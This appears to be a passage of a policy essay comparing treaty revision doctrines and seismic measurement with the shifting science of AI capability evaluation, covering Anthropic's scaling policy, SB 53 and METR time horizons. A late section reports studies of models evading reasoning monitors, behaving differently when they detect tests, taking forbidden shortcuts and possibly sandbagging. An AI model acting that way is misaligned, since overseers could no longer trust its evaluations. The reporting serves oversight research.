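A state that invokes either article must notify the other parties of its reasons and normally wait at least three months for objections. If the plea succeeds, error invalidates the state's consent, while changed circumstances allow it to leave or suspend the treaty. Neither article provides for revising the treaty's terms, such as by replacing 5 kt with 20 kt.

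### Hungary and the Danube dams

In 1977 Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed to build a joint system of dams, locks and hydroelectric plants on the Danube, at Gabčíkovo in Slovakia and Nagymaros in Hungary. Hungary suspended its work at Nagymaros in May 1989 and later abandoned it, citing the danger to groundwater, wetlands and Budapest's drinking water. Czechoslovakia went ahead with a substitute called Variant C. In May 1992 Hungary declared the treaty terminated, on six days' notice, and that October Czechoslovakia diverted most of the river onto its own territory.

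The International Court of Justice's *Case Concerning the Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Project* (1997) is the closest precedent for a state that wants to leave a treaty because it has learned more about a danger. Hungary and Slovakia, which had inherited the treaty in dispute, brought the case to the court.

Hungary first pleaded a state of necessity, an emergency defence that can excuse a breach but does not end a treaty. It had to show that a "grave and imminent peril" threatened an essential interest and that stopping work was the only way to protect it. The Court accepted that the environment was an essential interest and that a distant peril could count as imminent if it was certain to occur. But it found that the dangers were still uncertain in 1989, and that Hungary had other ways to deal with them, such as treating the drinking water.

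Both sides had submitted a great deal of scientific evidence, and the Court said it did not need to decide whose was better. Governments therefore may not be able to rely on a court to settle a scientific dispute. The Court required the peril to be established when Hungary stopped work, so a respectable case that the project was dangerous was not enough.

Hungary also pleaded changed circumstances, citing the end of communism, the project's weaker economics, and progress in environmental knowledge and law. The Court found that these changes, even taken together, did not radically transform the obligations that remained. It added that new environmental knowledge had not been completely unforeseen. The treaty's terms also counted against Hungary, because they required the parties to protect water quality and nature and let them adapt their joint plan as they learned more.

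According to AWARD's *Gabcikovo-Nagymaros Project ICJ Judgment (1997)*, the court found that Hungary had no right to abandon the works, that Czechoslovakia had no right to put Variant C into operation, and that both had breached their obligations. The treaty remained in force.

Although the new knowledge did not release the parties from their obligations, it changed what they had to do, and the Court did not hold them to the plans of 1977. It said that states must take account of new environmental standards, which had developed partly because of new scientific insights, even when they continue projects begun in the past. It told the two governments to reassess the environmental effects of the Gabčíkovo plant and to agree on how much water to release into the old riverbed. It also saw no point in building the dam at Nagymaros any longer.

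This solution's weakness is that it depends on further negotiation. Slovakia asked the Court for an additional judgment in 1998, complaining that Hungary would not carry out the first one, but dropped the request in 2017 before the Court had ruled on it. Hungary and Slovakia had at least agreed to let the Court decide. Neither the United States nor China accepts its general jurisdiction, so they would have to give specific consent before it could hear a dispute over an AI treaty.

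### Withdrawal clauses

Governments seldom need these doctrines to leave an arms control treaty, because most such treaties have a withdrawal clause. Under the partial test ban of 1963, a party may withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject have jeopardized its supreme interests. Since the party itself decides, a new estimate of what monitors can detect would probably be enough to justify withdrawal. The United States used a similar clause, with six months' notice, to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002.

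Parties to environmental treaties can often withdraw without giving a reason. After the first few years, a party can leave the ozone treaty or the Kyoto Protocol on climate change with a year's notice, as Canada did with Kyoto in 2012. Under the Vienna Convention, a party to a treaty without a withdrawal clause is presumed to have no right to leave unless the parties intended one or the nature of the treaty implies it. A party with that right must give at least twelve months' notice.

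An easy exit makes governments more willing to sign when the evidence is uncertain, but it also lets any party leave when the science is revised. The notice period is the main protection for the other parties, because it gives them time to negotiate new terms or prepare for the treaty's collapse. Three months may be too short for an agreement on AI. A government could gather chips while it was still bound, start a large training run on the day its notice expired, and finish within three or four months.

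### Kyoto's fixed values for greenhouse gases

Negotiators can avoid some disputes over revisions by deciding in advance which numbers will count and for how long. The Kyoto Protocol, adopted in 1997, limited the combined total of a group of greenhouse gases. To calculate that total, countries multiplied their emissions of each gas by its global warming potential, which is the warming a tonne of the gas causes over a century compared with a tonne of carbon dioxide.

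The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate research for governments, put methane's global warming potential at 21 in 1995. It raised the figure to 25 in 2007 and 28 in 2013. Under Article 5 of the Kyoto Protocol, a revised value applied only to commitment periods that the parties adopted after the revision. Countries so used 21 throughout the first period, from 2008 to 2012, even though the panel had already replaced it. They used 25 for the second period.

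An example with invented figures shows what this prevented. Two countries each emitted 80 million tonnes of carbon dioxide and 2 million tonnes of methane in 1990. With methane at 21, each has a baseline of

80 + (2 × 21) = 122 million tonnes.

Both countries promise an 8% cut, which gives a limit of 112.2. Country A meets it by reducing methane to 1.3 million tonnes, although its carbon dioxide rises to 84 million. Country B meets it by reducing carbon dioxide to 70 million and leaves its methane unchanged.

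| Method | Country A | Country B | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methane at 21 | 111.3 | 112.0 | 112.2 |
| Methane at 28, old limit | 120.4 | 126.0 | 112.2 |
| Methane at 28, limit recalculated from 1990 | 120.4 | 126.0 | 125.1 |

If the value rises to 28, Country B's reported total grows by 12.5% although its emissions have not changed. Both countries then exceed the old limit. Recalculating the baseline brings Country A back within its limit but not Country B, which chose to cut the gas that now counts for less. Kyoto's rule protected a country that had planned its cuts in good faith, but it also gave countries too little reason to cut methane for several years after scientists knew methane's value was too low.

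Tsarapkin had asked for something similar in 1959, but he proposed no deadline for the diplomats to replace the experts' report. Under Kyoto, the old values lasted only for a set period, so a country that disliked them could press for new ones in the next round. The ozone treaty's adjustment clause instead lets a vote change the values for parties already bound.

An AI agreement could likewise name a particular version of a test and its scoring rules, and use them for a fixed period. The update that reversed the order of Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5 on Anthropic's virology test would then have had no legal effect until the next period. This approach works when the old measurement is miscalibrated but still useful. A methane value of 21 was too low, but parties could still use it to tell large emitters from small ones. A capability test can stop distinguishing dangerous models from harmless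 ones within months, once every new model passes it or developers learn to train for it. So the fixed period would have to be short, and the parties would need a way to end it early if someone showed that the test was worthless.

### How Anthropic rewrote its scaling policy

Companies can change a voluntary commitment without any of these legal devices. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, set capability levels and the safeguards each would require. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund quote the company's description of the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that kept the risks acceptable. That implied a pause if the safeguards were not ready.

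Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, removed this language. Anthropic kept its existing protections but turned the more demanding future ones, such as security against theft by governments, into recommendations for the whole industry. It added regular risk reports and a "roadmap" of published safety goals, which it does not treat as hard commitments.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons, the first being that its models' capability levels were far more ambiguous than it had expected. It wrote that the science of model evaluation "isn't well-developed enough to provide dispositive answers". Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic had supported a large laboratory trial to find out, and the results remained ambiguous, partly because more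 powerful models were available by the time such a study ended. The other two reasons were a political climate hostile to regulation and safeguards that no company could achieve alone.

The policy itself puts more weight on competition. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused and the rest did not, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Poor measurement made this problem worse because Anthropic never had the clear test result it hoped would persuade governments and rivals to take the same precautions.

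By the standard of Article 62, Anthropic could not have pleaded changed circumstances, because it had foreseen both problems. The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) records that in October 2024 the company dropped a fixed safety buffer between its current models and the next threshold, explaining that the science was not mature enough to determine how large the buffer should be. The policy also already allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent ones. But Anthropic did not need legal grounds to change the policy, because its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes and its board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

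Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defends it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He argues that the severe consequences attached to the measurements' results had begun to distort the measurements. If Anthropic had declared that a model crossed one of the higher thresholds, its policy would have required a damaging pause. Karnofsky felt enormous pressure to find that models lacked the relevant capabilities, though he does not think the company made unreasonable decisions. The conduct of the Soviet scientists at Geneva in 1959 supports his general point that severe consequences can distort measurement.

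Karnofsky says revision was far from easy, in reply to the objection that a commitment is worthless if its author can revise it at any time. He began pushing for the change in February 2025, a year before it took effect. He wants some friction in the process, but thinks people should judge a change on its merits and not presume that loosening a promise is wrong.

Critics object that people had relied on the promise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz (2026) credits the company with announcing the change before it had to break the old rule, but argues that the change makes later coordination between laboratories and between governments harder. He quotes Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher at Anthropic, once telling a critic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear". Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, says that Anthropic employees told him more than a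 dozen times that the policy bound the company.

Habryka nevertheless considers the old policy unworkable and thinks Anthropic was right to abandon it. The two sides therefore agree more than their tone suggests, since hardly anyone wanted the company to pause merely because it had said it would. They disagree about how far to trust its next promise. The critics have the better argument, at least where rivals are concerned, because a competitor most needs assurance when a promise has become hard to keep, and that is when Anthropic changed its policy. Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first and later viewed it more favourably, but they too worry that other companies will copy the looser commitments without the new reports.

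The threshold for automated AI research has since been a small test of Karnofsky's argument. Anthropic clarified its definition in April 2026 and revised it again in July, admitting that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on November 10 the company stated in an amended share prospectus that it had met the threshold. A day earlier, in its system card for Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had concluded that this model did not meet the threshold. The statements are compatible because the revised definition covers progress that the company either observes or expects, and the prospectus relied on what Anthropic expected from future models.

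Anthropic was willing to declare a threshold met once doing so no longer required a pause, as Karnofsky would have predicted. This is weak evidence for his view, though, because investors can also sue a company that sells shares if it leaves out an important risk.

On November 30, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). Its chief executive announced the decision in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Mowshowitz had promised in April to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at a significant cost, and it is too early to say whether this pause qualifies. The pause does show that a company can act with caution after giving up a promise to do so. But Anthropic chose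 the pause and can end it, so a rival cannot plan around it as it could around an obligation.

### When a company changes its framework under California law

Under California's SB 53, a large developer must follow its published framework only until it changes that framework. It then has 30 days to publish and justify any material modification (Mayer Brown, 2025). The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation (California Legislature, *SB 53*, 2025).

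The law does not require the justification to be good, and no official has to approve the change. A developer can therefore drop a test whether it has lost confidence in the test or dislikes the result. DLA Piper (2025) notes that the statute also leaves "material modification" undefined, so a company might treat a change in scoring as too minor to announce. But the company cannot lawfully ignore a framework that is still in force, which gives it a strong reason to make changes openly. Outsiders benefit somewhat from that openness even if they cannot stop the changes.

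The law may not apply to Anthropic's scaling policy, because the company meets its legal duties through a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework. Anthropic could loosen the scaling policy without having to justify the change to California, as long as it left the framework unchanged.

Anthropic's rule on timing is stricter than the statute. The company promises to publish a new version of its scaling policy on or before the day it takes effect, whereas SB 53 lets a developer change its framework first and explain the change up to 30 days later. Neither rule imposes a waiting period like the one in the test ban, which requires a government to keep obeying the treaty for three months after it announces its withdrawal.

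## Whether AI evaluations will be revised as seismic estimates were

Clauses that fix a test for a set period, or let the parties change a limit by vote, are easier to accept if the measurements eventually settle, as seismic measurements did. Seismologists could reliably identify underground explosions by the early 1970s and had good formulas for estimating yield by about 1990. If negotiators expect AI evaluations to follow the same course, they can treat revisions as a temporary problem. Otherwise, they will want an agreement that can function indefinitely without a dependable measure of capability.

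The revisions to METR's "time horizon", introduced in March 2025, are among the best documented in AI evaluation. None of the laws or company policies described earlier uses it as a threshold, but its history shows what would happen if one did.

### How METR measures a time horizon

A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer program can mark each attempt as a pass or a failure. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates. The model then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

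p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the time a human needs, h is the time horizon, and β determines how steeply p falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half.

According to METR (2026), a five-hour horizon means that a model has a 50% chance of completing a task that would take a person five hours. The model usually takes much less time than the person, and METR cautions that the horizon does not mean the model can work alone for five hours.

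### Why the estimate for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours

METR added Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, to its chart in February 2026. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an estimate of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In January, Cotra had expected the best model to reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but by early March she considered that forecast much too low.

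The interval was so wide because METR was running out of difficult tasks. By Cotra's count, the set contained 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. No task in the set took longer than 30 hours, so the upper part of the interval covers task lengths that METR had not tested.

A rough calculation shows how little the long tasks could reveal. Solving the formula for a success rate of 80% gives

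t = h / 4^(1/β)

By METR's figures, this 80% horizon is a little over one hour for Opus 4.6, which corresponds to a β of about 0.6. On a curve this shallow, a model with a 12-hour horizon should complete 50% of 12-hour tasks and one with a 24-hour horizon should complete 60%. The set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more. If a model either always or never solves a given task, luck in the choice of 31 tasks shifts its success rate by about 9 percentage points either way (one standard error), which is nearly as much as the 10-point difference between the two models.

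The estimate also depended on how METR analysed the results. METR (2026) reported in March that it had removed a mistaken extra term from its calculation, which had made the fitted curves too shallow. The correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. METR then tried other reasonable methods, and the table shows the results for Opus 4.6. The figures for the cap on task lengths and the errors in human times use percentages that METR gives for leading models in general.

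| Method | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Before the correction | At most 15 hours |
| METR's standard method | 11 hours 59 minutes |
| Task lengths capped at 8 hours | 10 to 11 hours |
| Every task under 15 minutes counted as solved | 9 hours |
| Allowance for errors in human times | About 8 hours, possibly 5 to 12 |
| Private tasks only | 7 hours 11 minutes |

An agreement restricting models with a time horizon above eight hours would have covered Opus 4.6 under the standard method, but not if its horizon were measured only on private tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks. Most of the gap between the two estimates came from a few optimization tasks at which the model was unusually good.

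The row for short tasks is stranger, because a strictly better performance gives a lower score. Models occasionally fail tasks that take a person only a few minutes. The fitted curve has to be shallow to accommodate those failures, so it falls more slowly as tasks get longer. A developer could therefore have lowered its model's measured horizon by eliminating careless mistakes. METR thinks the choice of tasks matters more than any of these choices of method, and most of the alternative results fall well within its published interval.

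### A new set of tasks

In January, METR (2026) replaced its first set of 170 tasks with a set of 228. It added 73 tasks, removed 15, and changed the definition, the human completion time, or both for another 53. It generally removed or changed a task because the description was confusing, the scoring contained errors, or a model could easily pass without doing the work. In all, METR dropped or altered 40% of the original set within a year of publishing its first results.

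METR then re-estimated the horizons of 14 models, including these four.

| Model | First set | New set | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (version 1106) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

GPT-5's horizon was 16 times GPT-4's on the first set and 59 times on the new one, though neither model had changed. The estimated doubling time for the leading models' horizons, counting from 2023, fell from 165 days to 131, which raised the implied growth from about 4.6-fold a year to about 6.9-fold.

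A benchmark score can overstate how useful a model is even after faulty tasks are removed. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, consists of real problems from public software projects. METR reported in March 2026 that the projects' maintainers would have rejected roughly half of recent AI agents' solutions that passed the benchmark's automated tests.

By May 2026 the new set was also too easy. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it included a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

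METR issued a larger update on November 20. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review, METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations. METR's researchers did not consider any of the designs useful, but they rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. In another, models did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

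These additions make the evaluation more relevant to AI research but harder to reproduce. A program can check whether code runs, but only a researcher can judge whether an evaluation is worth using, and another may disagree. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish.

### Thresholds that people settle by judgment

The same thing has happened to biological thresholds. Failing Anthropic's two long virology tasks could show that a model was too weak to help a novice make a known weapon. Mythos 5.1 passed both, which left that possibility open but did not show that the model would provide significant help in a real laboratory. Anthropic therefore treated the model as if it had crossed the threshold.

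In 1958, seismologists could use first motion to rule out an explosion but never to confirm one. Similarly, a low score from a well-elicited model is good evidence that it lacks an ability, while a high score on a proxy leaves open whether it has the ability. A model that scores high on every quick test resembles an unidentified seismic event. Governments at Geneva at least knew they would investigate such an event by sending inspectors. The nearest equivalent for a biological threshold is a controlled trial in which novices attempt laboratory work with the model's help. Anthropic supported one such trial, which was inconclusive.

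Better seismology reduced the number of unidentified events almost to zero. AI evaluators, however, have to judge more cases as models improve, because more models pass the quick tests until somebody writes a harder one.

Even a numerical threshold can require judgment to apply. In early November 2026, Anthropic wrote in its share prospectus that it "may imminently meet" its threshold of doubled research progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thought the company had probably already met it.

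### A physical quantity and a chosen set of tasks

The definition of a nuclear explosion's yield does not depend on how anyone measures it. When American and Soviet scientists disagreed in 1959 about the seismic magnitude of a 1 kt explosion, both were estimating the same relation between yield and magnitude, so later data could settle the question. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, argue that AI lacks such an objective reference. They contrast it with a 1987 treaty that banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors told the two apart by measuring neutrons. Experts from either country could check those readings against objective standards, whereas no comparable method can establish in advance that an AI system will be harmful. They consider attempts to infer a model's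 abilities from its internal workings too immature to convince experts generally.

The time horizon has physical units, since anyone can time a person with a clock, but its value depends on which tasks METR includes. METR acknowledges that the tasks in its January set probably had a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and so reflected a slightly different trend. Seismologists' revised formulas came closer to the true yield, but METR's revision both corrected errors and changed the quantity METR was estimating, and nobody can fully separate the two effects.

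Human time is also an uneven scale for difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, then rose almost steadily. A model therefore has to improve much more to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours than from 3 minutes to 30, although both are tenfold increases. Fithian's curve plays the same role as the formulas that convert magnitude to yield, and it should let evaluators correct the scale. But it is based on one collection of tasks, and nobody knows whether it would hold for another, such as one in laboratory biology.

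AI evaluation does differ from seismology, but the difference is easy to exaggerate. Magnitude is a human convention too, and the yield it implied depended on the test site. Yield was only a proxy for how much a test contributed to a rival's weapons, which was what governments cared about. Seismologists did have the advantage that they could argue about yield separately from its military importance and check their estimates against explosions whose yield they knew. AI evaluators have no model whose "true" capability somebody has established by other means.

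### How quickly the estimates change

The first reversal in seismic estimates took only four months, but the important changes after that came years apart. Between January and November 2026, the time horizon had a new task set, a corrected calculation, a warning about its upper range and a major update.

More importantly, the AI systems being evaluated also change. A 5 kt explosion released the same energy in 1980 as in 1958, so three decades of research improved knowledge of a fixed subject, and old records, such as those of Rainier, stayed useful. METR, by contrast, re-estimated only 14 of 33 models with its new tasks. Some of the others were no longer publicly available, and some would have needed large changes to the software that connects a model to its tools. METR therefore had to combine old estimates for the earliest models with new estimates for the rest to produce a long-run trend.

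The loss of old models is partly avoidable. An agreement could require developers to preserve them and give evaluators access, so that evaluators could start a new test with models whose earlier results were known. New models would arrive just as quickly, but evaluators could tell how much a revision had changed the measurement and how much the models had improved.

### Test subjects that may recognise the test

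To hide an explosion in a cavity, a government had to plan the deception and pay for the digging, but an AI model may behave differently during a test without anyone at the company having decided that it should.

In August 2025 METR researchers found that models from three companies struggled to evade monitors that read their reasoning. That October another METR study found that small models could learn to evade larger monitors. In April 2026 METR showed that a small amount of training could raise how often models controlled what they wrote in their reasoning, from an average of 2.9% of cases to 8.8%. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra reported that November that the model showed more signs of knowing when it was being evaluated and, in some tests, was better at evading such monitors. These results point fairly clearly to models getting better at evading monitors,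 although the studies used different models and methods.

Anthropic has seen a similar rise in evaluation awareness. In its audits, an investigator with tools for examining a model's internal workings reviews each transcript, and a judge model scores the signs of evaluation awareness from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the awareness appears to have influenced something the model did. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 reached this level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic gave almost no indication of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or whether it made the results look better or worse. Without that information, readers have reason to trust the results less but no way to correct them.

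A small experiment suggests how much a model's behaviour can change when it is told that it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of attempts at a task that was an obvious trap. When the experimenter added a line to the prompt saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line made little difference to Fable 5.1, released about ten weeks earlier, which took the shortcut in 57% of attempts without the line and 53% with it. Fable 5.2 hardly ever cheated in most other traps, yet it exploited a weakness in an ordinary programming task that was not designed as a trap. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

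Evaluation awareness can also make a model look worse. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety evaluations and in similar situations during real use. All six did worse in the evaluations, and the gaps were largest in the models that most often misjudged what a test was about. Telling a model only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the test's correct purpose shifted the results substantially in one direction, and telling it a false purpose shifted them substantially in the other.

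The two findings can be reconciled, because the line peralice added mentioned the purpose of the benchmark, the kind of information that mattered in OpenAI's experiment. If models respond to what they think a test measures, designers may reduce the effect by making its purpose harder to guess. They would have to keep doing so as models get better at guessing.

Decoupling an explosion in a cavity always makes it look smaller, so negotiators could at least allow for it with a stricter limit. Evaluation awareness is harder to allow for because it may push a result in either direction, and the size of the effect can change from one version of a model to the next. But most of this evidence concerns how models choose to behave, whereas a dangerous-capability evaluation measures what they can do. To defeat one, a model would have to underperform on purpose, which Anthropic did not observe in Mythos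 5.1. For now, evaluation awareness is a more serious problem for agreements that rely on tests of a model's intentions, such as a proposal to lift a limit once developers can show that their models are trustworthy.

Developers have begun to rely less on tests a model might recognise. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists simulations of real use and monitoring during training and deployment alongside fixed tests, much as seismologists came to compare different kinds of waves. But outsiders depend on OpenAI for most of this evidence.

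### Reasons to expect the field to mature

*What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis, 2026) treats AI safety evaluations as experiments like any others. Batalis, who works on AI and biology at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, recommends two questions that biologists learn to ask of every paper: what the experiment measured, and which claims that result supports. For example, a standard laboratory test can show that treated cells contain less of a protein, but it does not by itself show that the treatment stopped the cells from making it, since they might have broken it down faster. Many AI evaluations fail in this ordinary way, and other sciences have learned to handle such failures with controls and replication.

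METR's record gives some grounds for optimism. It published its mistakes, and most of its revised horizons lay within the intervals it had given before. The only exception in the table above is GPT-4, whose new horizon of 3.6 minutes fell just below the old lower bound of 4.0. The Geneva experts of 1958 did much worse, since Romney's figures a few months later lay far outside their range. New tasks also helped lower the upper bound for Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times.

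The rate of progress may be easier to measure than its level. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results with the uncertainty in human working times included. A systematic error in those times could move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time never moved by more than 10%. That is encouraging for any threshold defined by the pace of progress. However, the new task set had already shortened the doubling time by about a fifth, so the trend is less robust to a change of tasks than to errors in timing. ErnestScribbler also could not test whether METR had given the harder tasks to stronger people, a possible source of bias.

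AI evaluators can copy a model, run it thousands of times with small changes to the task, and examine its internal workings. Seismologists could not do this with a nuclear explosion, which happens once, far underground. Seismology settled partly because the American government paid for much more research after 1959, but bigger arrays alone would not have made first motion a reliable test, and seismologists needed a different one. Methods that examine a model's internals are the most obvious candidate for a similar advance in AI. Their immaturity in 2026 is weak evidence against them, since the surface-wave method was also unproven when the negotiators needed it.

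### Reasons to think there is nothing to converge on

Cotra suspects that the time horizon may stop making sense once tasks take people several weeks. A one-hour debugging job is almost impossible to divide among several people, because each step depends on the last. A month-long project is easier to divide, and a project that takes years nearly always consists of smaller ones. If so, few year-long projects are single tasks in the way that the debugging job is, and a model that could reliably do two weeks of work might manage projects of almost any size. A horizon of 1,000 hours would then describe how people organise their work more than how capable the model is. Cotra doubts that this is entirely true, since dividing a six-month project cleanly might itself take two months. One of her colleagues has proposed instead measuring difficulty by how long a whole team would need, which would again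 change what is being measured.

Benchmark results also differ greatly from results at work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares time horizons with internal data from OpenAI and Google. At a success rate of 80%, Naam's estimate for the leading models on September 1 is 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's central figure for its own research tasks (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). When Naam compares the same models, the ratios fall to 33 and 41, so much of the larger gap comes from comparing different models.

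These ratios are uncertain. Naam calculates the longer horizons from a different index of capability because METR had not measured the models directly. Employees may also give a model tasks that nobody could complete. But OpenAI reported that its models do worse on work assigned by employees than on METR's original tasks. Even if the true ratio is much smaller than 33, a treaty threshold in hours would correspond to very different levels of capability depending on whose tasks the parties used.

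On nearly every benchmark, a higher score usually indicates a more capable model but does not show how much more capable, because equal steps in score may not be equal steps in ability. Fithian's result is one example. Pretraining loss is easier to recompute, but its link to capability has also shifted.

This argument is strongest against a single number for general capability. It is weaker against narrow questions, such as whether a model can help a novice grow a particular virus. A large enough trial could answer that question, but it would be slow and expensive, and researchers are not allowed to let participants make real weapons. A similar shortage of full-scale experiments kept the size of the decoupling effect uncertain for decades.

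### Evidence that would decide between them

To test whether capability is a stable quantity, researchers could preserve several models and have separate teams measure them, each using tasks it chose independently. The teams would publish their uncertainty intervals before comparing results. If capability is stable, their estimates should converge as they add tasks and correct errors, as the American and Soviet magnitude formulas eventually did. If the estimates still differ by half after several rounds, as some of METR's did between its two task sets, better funding alone is unlikely to make them agree.

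The ratio between benchmark results and real work would be just as revealing. A ratio of 33 that stayed the same from one model to the next would do little harm, because evaluators could correct for it as seismologists corrected for the rock at Semipalatinsk. Naam argues that the gap is growing every month. If independent data from several companies confirm this, and the growth follows no predictable pattern, a threshold set on a benchmark would gradually stop tracking what it was meant to limit. The same reasoning applies to the difference between evaluations and real use, which OpenAI has begun to track directly.

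For biology, researchers could run a laboratory trial on an older model that stays fixed throughout. The trial would come too late to settle whether that model was safe to release, but it would show whether the quick tests predict how much a novice gains from a model's help, a calibration they now lack. If test scores and laboratory results rose together across three or four models, evaluators could use the quick tests on new models with much more confidence.

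Different teams might well agree on which of two models is more capable but not on how far apart they are. A limit set in hours or points would then be a poor choice. Parties could instead name a preserved model as the reference and restrict any model that clearly outperforms it on tests they both accept. They would still disagree about close cases, such as Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5 on Anthropic's virology test.
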